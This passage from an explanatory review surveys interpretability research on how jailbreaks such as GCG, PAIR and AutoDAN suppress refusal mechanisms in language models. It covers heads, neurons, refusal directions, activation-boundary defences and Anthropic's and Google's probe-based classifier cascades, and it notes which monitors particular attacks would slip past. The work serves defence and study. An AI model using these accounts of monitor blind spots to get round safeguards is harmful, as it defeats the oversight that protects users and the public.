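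refusal score = c·u(Sorry) − c·u(Sure)

Here c is the component's output and u(word) is the vector the model's last step uses to score that word. Head 14 in layer 21 contributed most to refusing harmful prompts, and head 4 in layer 26 contributed most to affirmative answers. Both heads kept these roles in Vicuna 7B despite its extra fine-tuning.

The table gives the activity of both heads in Llama 2 7B. A score of 1 is the average on plain harmful prompts for the refusal head, and the average on harmless prompts for the affirmation head.

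| Prompt | Refusal head | Affirmation head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Harmless request | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| GCG (optimised suffix) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| PAIR (rewritten by another model) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| ReNeLLM (rewritten and nested in a task) | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| CodeChameleon (encoding) | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| GPTFuzz (altered templates) | 0.28 | 0.07 |
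| AutoDAN (evolved prompts) | 0.76 | 0.02 |

He and colleagues conclude that all seven attacks suppress the refusal components and strengthen the affirmation ones, but their figures vary by attack. GCG and PAIR left the refusal head at full strength and activated the affirmation head. GPTFuzz did nearly the opposite, and DeepInception suppressed the refusal head and activated the affirmation head. A monitor that tracked only this model's refusal head would miss suffix attacks such as GCG.

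AutoDAN is unusual for a jailbreak because the refusal head is fairly active and the affirmation head is inactive. In an example that He and colleagues tracked token by token, the model began with a refusal and then answered anyway, and the refusal head's activity faded during the response. A detector that measured activity only before the first word would have registered something close to a normal refusal. The researchers propose monitoring the heads and the probe throughout the response, but they haven't tested such a detector.

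The researchers also found that the shift in the heads correlated with how safe the probe judged a prompt to be, at 0.64 to 0.79 depending on the model. Some correlation is expected, because they used the probe's direction to choose the words that identified the heads. They also scored the heads' contributions without switching them off, which gives weaker evidence about cause than blocking attention to a suffix.

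### Safety neurons and SafeTuning

Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. In *Unraveling LLM Jailbreaks Through Safety Knowledge Neurons*, Zhao and Huang (2025), a different team from the one behind Latent Guard, measured a neuron's contribution as its activation times the length of its vector. They listed the top contributors in each layer on harmful prompts, removed any that also ranked near the top on harmless ones, and called the rest safety knowledge neurons.

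The subtraction matters because many of the neurons that contribute most have general functions. When the researchers adjusted neurons without the subtraction, a model asked about firearms gave an answer about fire.

In Llama 2 7B, the outputs of the safety neurons were added up and translated into words. From about layer 10, harmful prompts gave words such as "cannot" and "ban", while harmless prompts gave words such as "Answer" and "Execute". In a test of causation, the neurons were pushed towards the pattern they typically show on harmful prompts. Vicuna 7B then refused 92% of a set of harmless requests, and Llama 2 7B refused all of them.

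The SafeTuning defence uses the same push to make a model generate refusals to harmful requests. It then fine-tunes the model on 300 pairs of requests and refusals, changing only the weights of the safety neurons. The table gives attack success on 100 harmful requests and the AlpacaEval win rate.

| Attack or test | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 33% → 0% | 10% → 1% |
| PAIR | 66% → 5% | 1% → 0% |
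| Prompt refined by random search | 95% → 13% | 69% → 1% |
| AIM (hand-written persona) | 68% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 61.5% → 54.1% | 58.6% → 60.0% |

Unlike the defence against hijacking, SafeTuning worked on several families of attack. It strengthens refusal itself and doesn't depend on how an attack bypasses refusal. Zhao and Huang also tested a simple filter that rejects unreadable text. The filter stopped every GCG attack, but the random-search attack still succeeded 70% of the time on Vicuna, and that model's win rate fell to 41.0%.

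The researchers counted an attack as successful if the response was meaningful and didn't start with a refusal, judging by keywords in the first 32 tokens. A model that refuses and then complies, as Llama 2 did with AutoDAN, would therefore be counted as safe. Harmfulness ratings from a second model also fell sharply, which makes this less worrying. It is also unclear how much the choice of neurons matters, since fine-tuning on 300 refusals might help wherever it is applied. Tuning an equal number of randomly chosen neurons would be a useful control.

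Studies disagree on how many safety neurons there are and where they lie. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* puts them at about 5% of neurons. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* reports that they make up less than 1% of all parameters, lie mostly in the attention layers and differ between languages. Search methods explain part of this disagreement, since Zhao and Huang looked only in the MLP layers. The difference between languages is harder to reconcile with Wang et al.'s finding that one refusal direction works across many languages, though different neurons might contribute to the same direction.

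These neurons don't seem to be reserved for safety either. An earlier version of *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) found that the key neurons for safety and for helpfulness overlap heavily but need different activation patterns. Activating the shared neurons in the pattern for helpfulness made the model less safe, and activating them in the pattern for safety made it less helpful. The study also used the neurons' activations to predict, before the model had written anything, whether its response would be harmful.

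### What sparse autoencoders add

Sparse autoencoders offer a way to study units that are neither single neurons nor whole activations. They approximate an activation h as a weighted sum over a long list of vectors:

h ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b

Each vector v is a feature, each f is the strength of that feature in the current activation, and b is a constant. Training penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once, so most strengths are zero for any given token. Researchers can look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and try to describe what it responds to.

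In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to study refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. In each layer, they took the ten features closest to the refusal direction, estimated how much each affects the start of the response, and kept the 20 most influential overall. Reversing these features stopped the models from refusing. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues also searched for such features in the same two models, starting from the refusal direction. The method depends on the claim that a few directions control refusal, and it breaks the refusal direction into smaller parts.

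Yeo and colleagues found some features in all seven categories of harm they examined and others in only some categories. The common features had more effect on refusal, so they treated these as refusal features and the specific ones as harm features. When they suppressed the harm features, the activity of the refusal features fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing a random set of features 100 times larger reduced it by only 5% and 19%. This is causal evidence, at a finer scale, that the representation of harm contributes to refusal.

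One study compared disguised harmful prompts with plain versions of the same requests. When the disguise worked, the refusal features were 73% weaker in Gemma and 40% weaker in Llama. When it failed, they were only 18% and 10% weaker. When the disguise worked, the harm features were also 49% weaker in Gemma, but only 10% weaker in Llama. Whether a jailbreak hides the harm or only stops the refusal may therefore depend on the model as well as the attack.

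They also followed refusal features one token at a time through suffixes made of readable words that present the request as harmless. In one Gemma example, a single framing word caused most of the drop in the refusal features. Once that word was present, suppressing the harm features as well made little further difference, so the word seems to interfere with the same route from harm features to refusal features. Averaged over the test prompts, the full suffix suppressed the refusal features by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama.

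Yeo and colleagues then compared a probe that used only the refusal features with one that used the whole activation. They trained both on plain harmful and harmless requests and tested them on plain harmful requests and on disguised ones that had jailbroken the model. Because the model had not refused the jailbreaks, the correct label for them was *harmless*. The feature probe gave this label to 85% of the jailbreaks in Gemma and 66% in Llama, compared with 52% and 3% for the whole-activation probe.

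Tracking refusal better doesn't make the feature probe a better jailbreak detector. A defender wants jailbreaks to be classified as harmful, and in Llama the full probe still did this for 97% of the successful ones. Combining the two probes might work better than using either alone, because a prompt that the full probe marks as harmful and the feature probe marks as unrefused is probably a jailbreak. However, the test set contained only harmful prompts, so it can't be used to measure the false positive rate.

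### One jailbreak traced in Claude

The most detailed traces follow a single prompt from input to output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, presents several. The researchers approximated the model's MLP layers with a relative of the sparse autoencoder and mapped which features influenced which others. One of the prompts was a jailbreak that disguised the word "bomb" so that the model had to piece the word together.

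At first the model didn't refuse, because it had not combined the pieces into a representation of a bomb before it wrote the word "bomb". Once the word was in its output, a separate circuit could identify the request as dangerous. The refusal was still delayed because the model's tendency to finish a grammatical sentence competed with it.

A detector that checked only the prompt would probably have failed here, because there was little harm signal until the answer had begun. In the role-play attacks that Chowdhury and colleagues studied, by contrast, most of the signal was present at the request.

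A follow-up on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread used a harmless question about how to detect a bomb. Claude refused the plain question as though it were about making one, but fully answered the disguised version. When the researchers strongly suppressed a group of features associated with refusing, the features for "making" stopped activating and Claude correctly described the topic as bomb detection. In this case, the refusal features affected how Claude described the request, which would not be expected if recognizing harm simply led to refusal.

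Traces like these explain individual prompts, and it isn't obvious how to turn them into a monitor for millions of conversations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on a long-term effort to understand models fully. The team now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring internal activations.

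### Single neurons as detectors

An option that takes less compute is to find neurons that already respond to harmful text and use them directly. Researchers long doubted that this would work, because a single neuron often activates on unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that it helps to look at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds both to a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and to the Gospel writer John, and in both cases it adds "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

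*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), also from the Anthropic Fellows Program, tested neurons in open-weight models as detectors of harmful text. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons without needing labelled examples, using the neurons' descriptions, the passages that activate them most and what they contribute to the output. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

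That makes neurons most useful when a new kind of harm appears and nobody has collected examples of it. A defender who has examples is usually better off training a classifier. Recognising harmful text is easier than recognising a jailbreak that disguises it, so the result doesn't show that single neurons would catch attacks.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), at the interpretability company Goodfire, take a similar view in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, calling neurons sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely. Their sparsity figures come from one model, while inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured a more varied set of 23. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number of them, to keep their predictions almost unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. Even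 if each neuron is easy to interpret, a defender may have to follow far more of them to trace an attack through a large model than through a small one.

### One family of attack, on small models

Attention hijacking is the best-traced mechanism, but the evidence covers one family of attack on models with up to eight billion parameters, and most of it comes from Gemma 2 2B. Ben-Tov and colleagues found much weaker hijacking in the hand-written jailbreak they used for comparison, so their defence may do little against attacks written in ordinary language. They leave other kinds of attack to future work.

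Results vary even among suffix attacks. Yeo and colleagues found GCG ineffective on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, but Ben-Tov and colleagues had jailbroken both models with it. The two teams used different classifiers to judge success and may have run the optimisation differently.

Other attacks seem to need their own explanations. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a jailbreak as a conflict between continuing a text and refusing, which is more like the competition in the Claude trace than like hijacking. A defender who relies on tracing may therefore need a new analysis for each family of attack, and would have to recheck it whenever the model changes.

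## The case that there is no single pattern to find

Sceptics doubt that refusal depends on something compact that an attack has to disturb, as researchers usually assume when they look for directions, heads or neurons. Subtracting one average activation from another always gives one vector, whether a model has one refusal mechanism or many, so the method can't show that this vector is the only one that matters. The vector may also reflect the prompts' wording or topic more than their harmfulness.

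### Searching for other refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for directions by their effects instead of by averaging. They start with a random vector r and adjust it in many small steps to reduce an error score, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The score is

L = L(ablate) + 0.2 L(add) + L(retain)

The first term is low if the model answers harmful prompts with r removed, and the second is low if it refuses harmless prompts with r added. The third is low if removing r doesn't change its answers to harmless prompts.

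The researchers tried this on seven Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Removing the optimised direction stopped refusals about as well as removing the difference-in-means direction, but the drop in TruthfulQA scores was about 40% smaller on average. In Gemma 2 2B, the score fell from 55.8 to 51.4, compared with 47.8 for difference-in-means. Some of the damage that Arditi and colleagues saw on this test therefore seems to come from parts of their direction that aren't needed to control refusal.

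Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for whole regions of refusal directions, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every vector of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0

where the b vectors are at right angles to each other. A two-dimensional cone of this kind is a quarter of a plane, and a three-dimensional one is like the corner of a room. The researchers optimised the b vectors so that every direction in the cone would control refusal, and tested 256 random directions from each cone.

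They found working cones with up to five dimensions in all the models. As they added dimensions, the weakest directions in the cone became less effective, especially in small models. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit levelled off at four dimensions. Refusal therefore isn't one-dimensional in these models, but five dimensions is still very few compared with the 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions of an activation in the Qwen models.

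### What independence means

Directions at right angles may still affect each other. Removing one leaves the other unchanged at that layer, but it changes the activation from which later layers compute their outputs. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction at right angles to the difference-in-means direction, and removing either one weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore use a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions p and q meet it if, at every layer considered,

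cos(h, p) = cos(h with q removed, p)

cos(h, q) = cos(h with p removed, q)

where h is the activation, and "removed" means removed at every layer up to that point. In words, taking out one direction doesn't change how strongly the other is present.

The researchers added a penalty for breaking this rule and found several directions that nearly satisfied it. Removing any one of them stopped refusals more often than removing a random vector, although each new direction worked less well than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more together worked better than removing the difference-in-means direction. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar improvement.

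A search like this could find directions that no real prompt would affect. To check, the researchers optimised adversarial suffixes partly to lower the model's activation along the first independent direction. The suffixes did lower it, and they jailbroke the model 36% of the time. Prompts can therefore affect this direction, but the test doesn't show that ordinary jailbreaks do.

Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. They have good evidence that refusal can be switched off in several ways, but the claim that the mechanisms are distinct goes further than that evidence. The penalty covers only the first 90% of layers, so the directions may still converge near the output. They also optimised every direction towards the same example answers, generated with the difference-in-means direction, and acknowledge that using the same answers may have limited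 the search.

### Small samples and the safety boundary

Studies also disagree about where in the network jailbreaks act, with some pointing to early layers and others to middle or deep ones. They disagree too about whether the shift is gradual or sudden. In *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) attribute these disagreements to small samples, typically of only about 100 prompts. They recorded Vicuna 7B's activations on 32,507 prompts: 20,000 harmless prompts, 8,556 plain harmful requests and 3,951 jailbreaks made with seven methods.

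First, they repeated earlier analyses with more data. With 100 prompts of each type, as in a 2024 study led by Zeqing He, a straight line separated harmful from harmless prompts in the first layer, and most jailbreaks fell on the harmless side. With 5,000 harmful and harmless prompts, a straight line no longer separated the two groups, and about half of the jailbreaks lay with the harmful prompts. In another comparison, the jailbreaks looked close to harmless prompts when there were 60 examples per type, but separate from both groups when there were 500.

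This is a good reason to distrust conclusions from small plots, but the larger dataset has gaps too. One method supplied nearly half of the jailbreaks, while PAIR supplied only 110. Gao and colleagues also reduced activations of 4,096 numbers to two dimensions. Groups that overlap there can still be easy to separate in the full space, so the overlap doesn't show that a linear probe would fail.

In their account, plain harmful requests occupy a closed region of activation space, and jailbreaks escape it instead of crossing a single line. They call the edge of this region the safety boundary. To estimate where it lies, they moved the activations of harmful prompts a distance d in a random direction u:

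h′ = h + d·u

With no shift, the model refused more than 99% of the prompts. In the first layer, refusals dropped sharply at distances between 10 and 20. Gao and colleagues approximate the boundary as the distance at which refusals drop most steeply, and they found that this distance increased with depth. They conclude that early and middle layers are the most vulnerable.

The random shifts don't follow any known refusal direction, which fits the idea that there are many ways to get past a model's refusals. But a large shift disrupts everything the model is computing, and the researchers counted any response without a refusal phrase as a safety failure, even if it was nonsense. In one example, the model complied at a distance of 30, refused at 80 and complied again at 100, so there isn't a clean boundary between refusing and complying. Activations also tend to be larger in deeper layers,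 which could explain why it takes a larger shift to disrupt them.

### A defence that pulls activations back

Gao and colleagues built a defence on this idea, called Activation Boundary Defense. In selected layers, it replaces a number x in the activation with

x′ = α tanh(β(x − μ)) + μ

where μ is the average value, and α and β control how strong the correction is. The function tanh is almost a straight line near zero and flattens out further away. With α and β at 1 and μ at 0, a value of 0.2 barely changes, while a value of 3 becomes 0.995. The defence therefore mostly affects outliers.

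The layers and settings came from an automatic search using 400 harmful requests with a GCG suffix. The table gives attack success on a broader set of jailbreaks, again counting an attack as successful if the response contains no refusal phrase.

| Attack | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, a suffix for each request | 94.7% | 1.8% |
| GCG, one suffix for all requests | 12.5% | 0.3% |
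| COLD (optimised suffix) | 40.1% | 2.0% |
| AdvPrompter (written by a trained model) | 18.0% | 2.4% |
| PAIR (rewritten by another model) | 71.8% | 8.5% |
| AutoDAN (evolved prompts) | 97.5% | 79.2% |

The paper's main result is an average defence success rate of over 98%, but the average in this broader test was 86.5%, even counting plain harmful requests. AutoDAN accounts for most of the difference. It was also the attack that left the refusal head fairly active in He and colleagues' measurements, so it may get past refusal in an unusual way.

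On Vicuna 7B, the defence added less than 1% to the response time and left the quality of ordinary answers about the same. A competing defence, which asks the model to analyse the user's intention first, stopped every attack in a smaller test on that model, but it nearly doubled the response time and reduced average answer quality from 3.28 to 2.69 out of 5.

Gao and colleagues also cite the search's selection of mostly early and middle layers as support for their account. This is weak evidence because the search started with layers 2 and 12 switched on, and it selected exactly those layers for Llama 2.

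### Harm or just wording

Harmful test prompts tend to mention weapons and crimes, and harmless ones don't, so a direction computed from the two sets may track alarming vocabulary. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) tested how much single words affect refusals in eight open-weight models. Adding one unrelated alarming word to the end of a prompt raised refusal rates by 10 to 49 percentage points. In harmless prompts that the models had wrongly refused, replacing one word with a milder synonym lowered refusal rates by 3 to 28 points, while replacing a neutral word changed them by at most 2 points.

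To find out how such words affect a model internally, the researchers combined 96 prompts with 24 pairs of words, one alarming and one neutral. They subtracted the activation with the neutral word from the activation with the alarming one, which cancels out the effect of the request. They then averaged the differences to get a single direction. Adding this direction to the models' activations raised refusals in all eight models, and subtracting it lowered them.

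This result supports both sides. As the sceptics suspect, a direction can control refusal even though it comes entirely from words that play no part in the request. But in the model that Zhang and colleagues studied most closely, 21 of the 24 words pushed activations in nearly the same direction, as one would expect if refusal had a simple common control.

*The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) reports that probes for particular categories of harm also gave high scores to harmless words such as "say" and "top". The probes may have learned how words were used in the training examples instead of what makes a request harmful.

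Tone could mislead researchers too. Refusals are about the speaker ("I am not able to"), while helpful answers often give instructions. A direction computed from pairs of refusing and complying phrases might mainly separate these two styles. Arditi and colleagues compared harmful instructions with harmless ones, which makes this less of a concern, but their prompts could still differ in style. A proper test would use harmful and harmless content, each written both as commands and as plain statements.

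Topic seems to be a smaller problem, at least for the differences between refusal directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that the prompts behind its 11 directions covered overlapping subjects, with politics and law appearing in all 11 sets. The researchers also rewrote prompts to keep the topic but invite a different kind of refusal, then recomputed the direction. In four of six cases, steering with the new direction shifted the reasons the model gave for refusing. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, refusals that cited its abilities rose from 6 to 26 out of 50.

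In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) varied harm and alarming vocabulary separately and found that refusal depended mainly on harm, although alarming words also led to some refusals of harmless prompts. Kwon's harm probe was still sensitive to phrasing. It gave an average score of 0.97 to harmful prompts like those in its training data, but only 0.49 to unsafe prompts phrased differently.

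### Less refusal without an attack

The refusal signal can also fall when nobody is attacking the model. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* used questions from a standard test of hazardous knowledge, either in their usual multiple-choice form or rewritten as open questions. For questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually refused in open form, the probability of a refusal opening fell from about 0.5 to about 0.05 when the researchers asked for a single letter as the answer. Telling the model that the question was multiple-choice had much less effect.

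The activations' cosine similarity with the refusal direction also fell, from 0.11 to 0.12 for the open questions to under 0.04 for the multiple-choice versions, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. Some of this drop may come from the extra text, since cosine similarity falls when the activation's components in other directions grow.

An ablation gives stronger evidence that choosing a letter competes with refusing. Switching off the ten attention heads that most favoured answer letters raised the probability of opening with a refusal from under 0.01 to about 0.05, while switching off random heads had little effect. The increase was small, though, and didn't appear in Qwen3-8B, where the change in cosine similarity was also weak.

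A monitor that checks for missing refusal could therefore flag an ordinary exam question. The flag would have some basis, because the model is giving information it would otherwise refuse to give. But the monitor would be detecting a lapse in refusal rather than an attack, and a defender might want to respond to the two differently.

### Useful without being unique

These findings don't overturn the result from Arditi and colleagues. As *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out, they selected their direction by checking that removing it stopped refusals, not by how well it fitted a set of labels. That test shows whether a direction controls refusal. A direction can pass it even if others would too, and even if it partly reflects vocabulary.

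The 11 directions in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* suggest how both sides could be partly right. Most pairs had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, so they overlapped without being the same. Steering with them had similar effects mainly at high strengths, and less similar effects at moderate strengths.

Removing the directions revealed larger differences. In Gemma 2 9B, removing a direction built from one kind of refusal stopped at most 14% of refusals across a mixed set of prompts, while removing the best direction built from a mixture of kinds stopped 81%. The researchers' explanation is that many kinds of refusal share a core of features, and particular kinds also have more specialised ones. A single direction can capture much of the core, but only if the prompts used to compute it are varied enough.

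### What each side predicts for a detector

Suppose a model refuses when a request's scores along two independent directions add up to more than 5. A plain harmful request scores 4 and 3, so the model refuses. An attack that lowers the second score to 0 leaves a total of 4, and the model answers. A monitor that reads only the first direction would register no change.

If a few directions are enough, such cases should be rare. A detector that uses one or two scores should do almost as well as a probe trained on the whole activation, and its errors should be similar across families of jailbreak. If the sceptics are right, the probe should do clearly better, and a detector built on one direction should miss some families almost entirely.

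Kwon concludes that the decision to refuse is spread over several dimensions in Qwen models, though the evidence is limited. No single direction from a set of matched comparisons predicted the decision with a score above 0.73, while a full linear probe reached about 0.85. However, a linear probe also uses a single direction, given by its weights, so the simple comparisons may simply have missed the best one. In SmolLM2, another small model, a single direction was enough.

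The safety boundary suggests a different design, which would flag any prompt whose activations fall outside the regions that familiar prompts occupy. This wouldn't require every jailbreak to shift activations in the same direction, but it would probably also flag unusual but harmless prompts.

The argument about wording leads to the most specific prediction. A detector that has learned vocabulary should flag harmless prompts that contain alarming words and miss harmful requests phrased in mild language. Developers can check for this before collecting any new jailbreaks by testing the detector on pairs of prompts that have almost the same wording but only one of which is harmful.

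## The case that a detector can be useful without being understood

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use probes to protect their models, although nobody has settled whether refusal depends on one direction or many. Their engineers collect large sets of harmful and harmless examples, train a probe to tell them apart, and measure how many attacks it misses and how many harmless requests it flags. If both numbers are low enough, the probe is useful, even when nobody knows what it responds to. It doesn't have to catch every attack, because it is only one of several safeguards.

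Two papers from January 2026 describe how this works in practice. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues) covers Anthropic's system, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues) covers Google's.

Much of the appeal of probes is their low cost. Checking every conversation with a second language model can double the cost of running a chatbot if the second model is about as capable as the first. A probe instead reuses activations that the protected model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on all layers of Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a classifier.

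### A linear probe on every layer

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on examples generated from a constitution, a written description of what a model may and may not help with. The 2025 version had one classifier for prompts and another for responses. Cunningham and colleagues found attacks that got past both because neither the prompt nor the response looked harmful on its own. They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which judges the response together with the prompt while the model is still writing. It was harder to evade but took 50% more compute to run.

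To reduce the computation needed, they trained a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4. At each token, the probe joins the activations from all layers into one list and computes a score, z, from it. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the score into a probability of harm. A score of 0 means 50%, and 3 means about 95%.

The researchers compared the probe with two external classifiers, separate language models that read the text of the exchange. The larger was a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, and the smaller was about a third of its size. The test set contained about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The training data contained no exchanges from these red-teamers. For a fair comparison, the researchers set each classifier's threshold so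 that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats.

Only about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe. It did better than the smaller external classifier and nearly as well as the larger one, although it had trained on only about a quarter of the available exchanges. More data didn't improve it. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers, as one would expect if it had partly learned to recognise the topic.

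Probes that used fewer layers let more attacks through, so no single layer seems to contain all the useful information. This doesn't settle the argument about directions, because a linear probe reads only one direction in each layer and still stopped most of these attacks.

### Scoring an answer while the model writes it

A detector that runs only on the complete answer would let the user read it first, so the probe has to score the text token by token. But its training labels apply to whole exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to deal with this mismatch.

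One was to average the scores over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄(t) = (z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−15)) / 16

Suppose one odd token scores 10 and the 15 before it each score −3. The average is about −2.2, so the exchange still counts as harmless. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens worked less well. For deployment, the researchers switched to a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it requires storing only one number instead of the last 16 scores.

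The other change was to the loss, the penalty that training reduces. Two exchanges can begin with the same harmless paragraph. One stays harmless, while the other goes on to explain how to make a weapon, so it is labelled *harmful* from the first token. An ordinary loss would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared paragraph, even though that paragraph is harmless.

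The softmax-weighted loss avoids this by giving each position a weight that depends on its score:

weight(t) = exp(z̄(t)/τ) / Σ exp(z̄(s)/τ)

The sum runs over all positions s in the exchange. The constant τ, which was 1 here, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores. The total penalty is the weighted sum of the penalties at each position.

For example, if an exchange has only three positions, which score −4, −4 and 3, their weights are about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. The table compares the total penalty under these weights with the total under equal weights.

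| Correct label | Equal weights | Softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.70 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.03 | 3.04 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe correctly gave the opening a low score and then a high score when the harm appeared, and the softmax weights barely penalise the low opening score. If the exchange is harmless, the last score is a false alarm that would have cut off a legitimate answer, and the softmax weights make the penalty about three times as large as equal weights would.

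Weighting positions by the absolute value of their scores would not work, because it would penalise the probe for confidently scoring a harmless opening as harmless. In the researchers' tests, smoothing and softmax weighting each reduced the attack success rate, and combining them reduced it most.

### Different errors from the probe and the text classifier

Averaging the probe's score with that of the larger external classifier stopped many more attacks than either did alone. Averaging the scores of the two external classifiers helped much less, although running that pair took more compute. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair using the same attacks they tested on, which makes the results look slightly better than they should, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the larger classifier.

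Combining detectors helps only if they fail on different attacks. Cunningham and colleagues checked whether they do by measuring how similarly pairs of detectors ranked the attacks from least to most suspicious. The probe and the larger external classifier agreed less than the two external classifiers did with each other, even though all three were trained on the same kind of data.

A likely reason is that both external classifiers are small language models that interpret the text themselves, while the probe has access to the protected model's interpretation. A small model may miss a well-disguised attack, but the protected model has to interpret the request correctly to answer it, and some of that interpretation may appear in its activations. Conversely, the probe may react to technical vocabulary in a harmless question that a text classifier correctly identifies as coursework. Cunningham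 and colleagues measured the disagreement but didn't test its cause.

### The cascade and its results

The final system, which Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, is a cascade. The probe scores every exchange while the model writes. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to an external classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

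Suppose the system refuses when the final score is above 0. An attack that scores 5 on the probe and −3 on the classifier gets 1.4, so the system refuses it, even though the classifier alone would have let it through. A harmless chemistry question that scores 2 and −4 gets −0.7, so the system answers it. However, the system can miss attacks that the probe scores low, because the external classifier never receives them, even ones it would easily have recognised.

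Since the probe can't refuse anything by itself, its threshold can be low. In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system in shadow mode, scoring real traffic without blocking any of it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the full system would have refused 0.05%.

The researchers also paid red-teamers up to $35,000 to break their systems. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The table compares four systems, with the computation used by the separate prompt and response classifiers set at 100%.

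| System | Cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with the probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The paper's clearest result is that the cascade with the probe uses about one-fortieth of the compute of the exchange classifier and one-eighth of that of the cascade without a probe. Whether it also refuses less traffic depends on the system it is compared with. Anthropic's 2025 system refused 0.38% of real traffic, but the researchers' own version of that design refused 0.073%, and both systems that used only exchange classifiers refused less than the one with the probe.

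The evidence on security is encouraging but thin. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the cascade with the probe. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours, and no attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. But they made 198,000 attempts, which would be expected to produce 1.7 vulnerabilities at the rate found for the cascade without a probe, so finding only one is weak evidence of an improvement. The protected models, the questions and the rewards also changed between some of the tests. It seems safer to conclude that the probe greatly reduced the computation the defence needed without an obvious loss of security.

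Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the software around the classifiers could also work as jailbreaks, regardless of what the classifiers had learned, and they recommend testing the whole system end to end.

### What share of refusals can be correct

When attacks are rare, most refusals may be mistakes even if Anthropic's system refuses only 0.05% of exchanges. Suppose it handles a million exchanges, ten of which are attacks. At the rates above, the probe escalates 55,000 exchanges and the system refuses 500. Even if it catches all ten attacks, the other 490 refusals are mistakes, so only 2% of refusals are correct.

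The cascade still filters a lot of traffic. Attacks make up one in 100,000 of all exchanges, at most one in 5,500 of those the probe escalates, and at most one in 50 of those the system refuses. If the probe refused everything it escalates, it would block 55,000 exchanges to stop at most ten attacks.

If only ten exchanges in a million were attacks, the system could refuse at most 20 for half of its refusals to be correct. That is 25 times fewer than the 500 it would refuse at the published rate of 0.05%. At the published rate, half of the refusals could be correct if there were 250 attacks per million exchanges. These attack numbers are invented, and the published rate doesn't separate correct refusals from mistaken ones. But the calculation shows why a company might accept a detector for withholding a single answer and still need more evidence before banning the user.

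### A short attack in a long prompt

Kramár and colleagues tried to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to separate from legitimate questions because a security engineer and an attacker may both ask how a particular break-in worked. The researchers trained probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and checked only the prompts.

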